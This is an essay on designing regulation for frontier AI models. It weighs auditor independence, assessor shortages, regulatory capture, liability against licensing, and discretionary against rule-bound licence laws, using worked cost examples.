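Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. The new system reduced such false reports by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better auditors. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

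This is strong evidence that an auditor's honesty depends on who hires, pays and checks them. Because the researchers introduced the features together, they could not measure the effect of each. AI safety is also harder to measure than pollution, because experts may disagree about how dangerous a model is, whereas an engineer can check a chimney reading by repeating it a few days later. But a second assessor could at least repeat the first assessor's tests on the same model.

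The FRONTIER Act would let officials order a second assessment to check the first, but it would not require random checks or pay assessors centrally. Unlike Anthropic's June framework, it also would not assign assessors.

Central payment could also help small developers. Suppose six developers each need a $10 million audit. If all six contributed to a $60 million fund in proportion to revenue, a developer with 1% of the industry's revenue would pay $600,000.

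### Too few assessors

A licensing system can fail because companies cannot find anyone to assess them. The EU tightened its rules for medical devices in 2021, and only private bodies qualified under the new rules could issue new certificates. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications and received about 2,000 certificates. The EU then gave manufacturers several more years to certify many devices already on sale, which favoured incumbents because makers of new devices still had to wait.

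The same could happen in AI, since only a few people know how to test frontier models and many of them work for the developers. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models a regulatory market, asks whether AI companies' staff would leave to found assessment firms or existing institutions would divide up the work. If three assessors could each take two clients and the five largest developers signed long contracts, only one place would be left for all other developers.

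A law could suspend the duty to be assessed for any developer that showed no assessor would accept it as a client, though some developers might not look very hard for one. A public assessor that must accept any applicant would be safer. Limits on long contracts would also help.

### The regulator's independence

Someone also has to oversee the regulator. An agency that cannot run its own tests must trust what developers and assessors tell it. It therefore needs enough experts to repeat important tests, although hiring them is expensive because AI companies pay far more than governments do.

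How the agency is funded also affects the risk of capture. The US Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from the banks it supervised, and a bank could move to another regulator by changing its type of charter. One bank, Washington Mutual, provided 12% to 15% of the office's revenue in the years before it collapsed in 2008. Senate investigators found that the office had identified serious problems at the bank but failed to make it fix them. Congress later abolished the office. A levy that every firm must pay removes the threat that a large firm will take its fees elsewhere. General taxation ends the agency's financial dependence on the industry, but a legislature that controls the budget can underfund the agency.

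Officials may also hope to work for the companies they regulate, as patent examiners appear to do. A law could make them wait a year or two before taking such a job. A longer ban might discourage the experts the agency needs from joining.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed another safeguard in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They would give a public-interest group access to all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with industry, and the same right to sue as the regulator. A company that had won over the regulator would then have to win over the group too. Groups could compete for the role, so another could replace one that industry had captured.

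In AI, a group with full access would see trade secrets and instructions for dangerous attacks, so its members would need security checks. A large developer might also fund a group to sue its smaller competitors. The FRONTIER Act would not let such groups sue, but it would let state attorneys general seek penalties for many violations, and many enforcers are harder to capture than one.

### Liability instead of a licence

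Liability avoids some of these problems, and its cost grows with the size of the business. If a model does an average of $1 of harm per user, a start-up with 10,000 users should expect to pay $10,000, and a company with 100 million users $100 million. By contrast, an audit might cost each of them $10 million.

Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) when liability fails. One problem is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 million has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer can expect to pay only $5 million, so it has too little reason to spend on prevention. A company worth $500 billion would face the full cost. Liability alone can therefore favour a small, dangerous developer over a large, careful one. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem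 but let insurers decide who could enter the market.

Victims may also be unable to prove their case. If a terrorist released a virus, victims might have to show that an AI model had helped and that better safeguards would have prevented the attack. Under strict liability, they would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but they would still have to prove that its model contributed. Lawsuits can take years, and money cannot make up for thousands of deaths. Defending a lawsuit also has fixed costs, which are harder for a start-up to pay.

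These objections are strongest for catastrophes, so a law could use licensing or audits for catastrophic risks and liability for ordinary harms. Ball (2025) proposes a different combination in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A developer that chose to be certified by a government-authorised private body would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Developers would not need a certificate to enter the market, but a certified incumbent would have a legal advantage over any newcomer that could not yet get one. Victims of misuse would also lose a way to recover their losses.

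### Two licence laws and one entrant

Two laws could both require a licence to release a frontier model and set the same safety standard, but differ in how much discretion they give officials. Under the discretionary law, officials may grant a licence once they are satisfied that a model meets the standard. They need not publish tests, meet a deadline or explain their decisions.

Under the rule-bound law, officials publish the tests but keep the exact questions secret, so developers cannot train models to memorise the answers. An agency assigns an assessor at random and pays the assessor from an industry levy. Officials must decide within 60 days and give written reasons. If they are late, a second panel has 15 days to decide. Officials may add an emergency test for a new danger, but it must apply to every developer, including those with models already on sale.

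A new company plans to finish its first model by July. It expects to earn $50 million a month from the model until the end of the year, when competitors will overtake it.

| Date | Discretionary law | Rule-bound law |
|---|---|---|
| January | Investors ask what a licence requires, and lawyers can only guess. | Investors read the tests and the timetable. |
| May | The company does not know what officials will test. | The company runs the published tests, finds that its model gives too much help with making viruses, and fixes it. |
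| 1 July | The company applies. | The company applies. |
| August | Officials learn of a new danger and privately ask the company for more evidence. | Officials publish an emergency test. Every developer has 30 days to pass, and the company's decision date moves from 30 August to 29 September. |
| September | Officials mention the virus problem for the first time. | The company passes and receives its licence on 29 September. |
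| October to December | The company fixes the problem and waits. | The company sells its model and earns $150 million. |

Neither law has let an unsafe model onto the market. Under the discretionary law, the company has earned nothing from the model and may have no decision to appeal, because officials have not refused it a licence. Without the emergency test, the rule-bound law would have required officials to license the model on 30 August despite the new danger.

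The discretionary law could have worked better if helpful officials had explained the tests in the spring and granted a licence by 1 August. The company would then have earned $250 million. If the only other possibility is no licence before the end of the year, investors who care only about average first-year revenue should prefer the discretionary law when the chance of quick approval is above 60%. A company whose executives already know the officials might reasonably expect better odds than that, but a newcomer usually could not.
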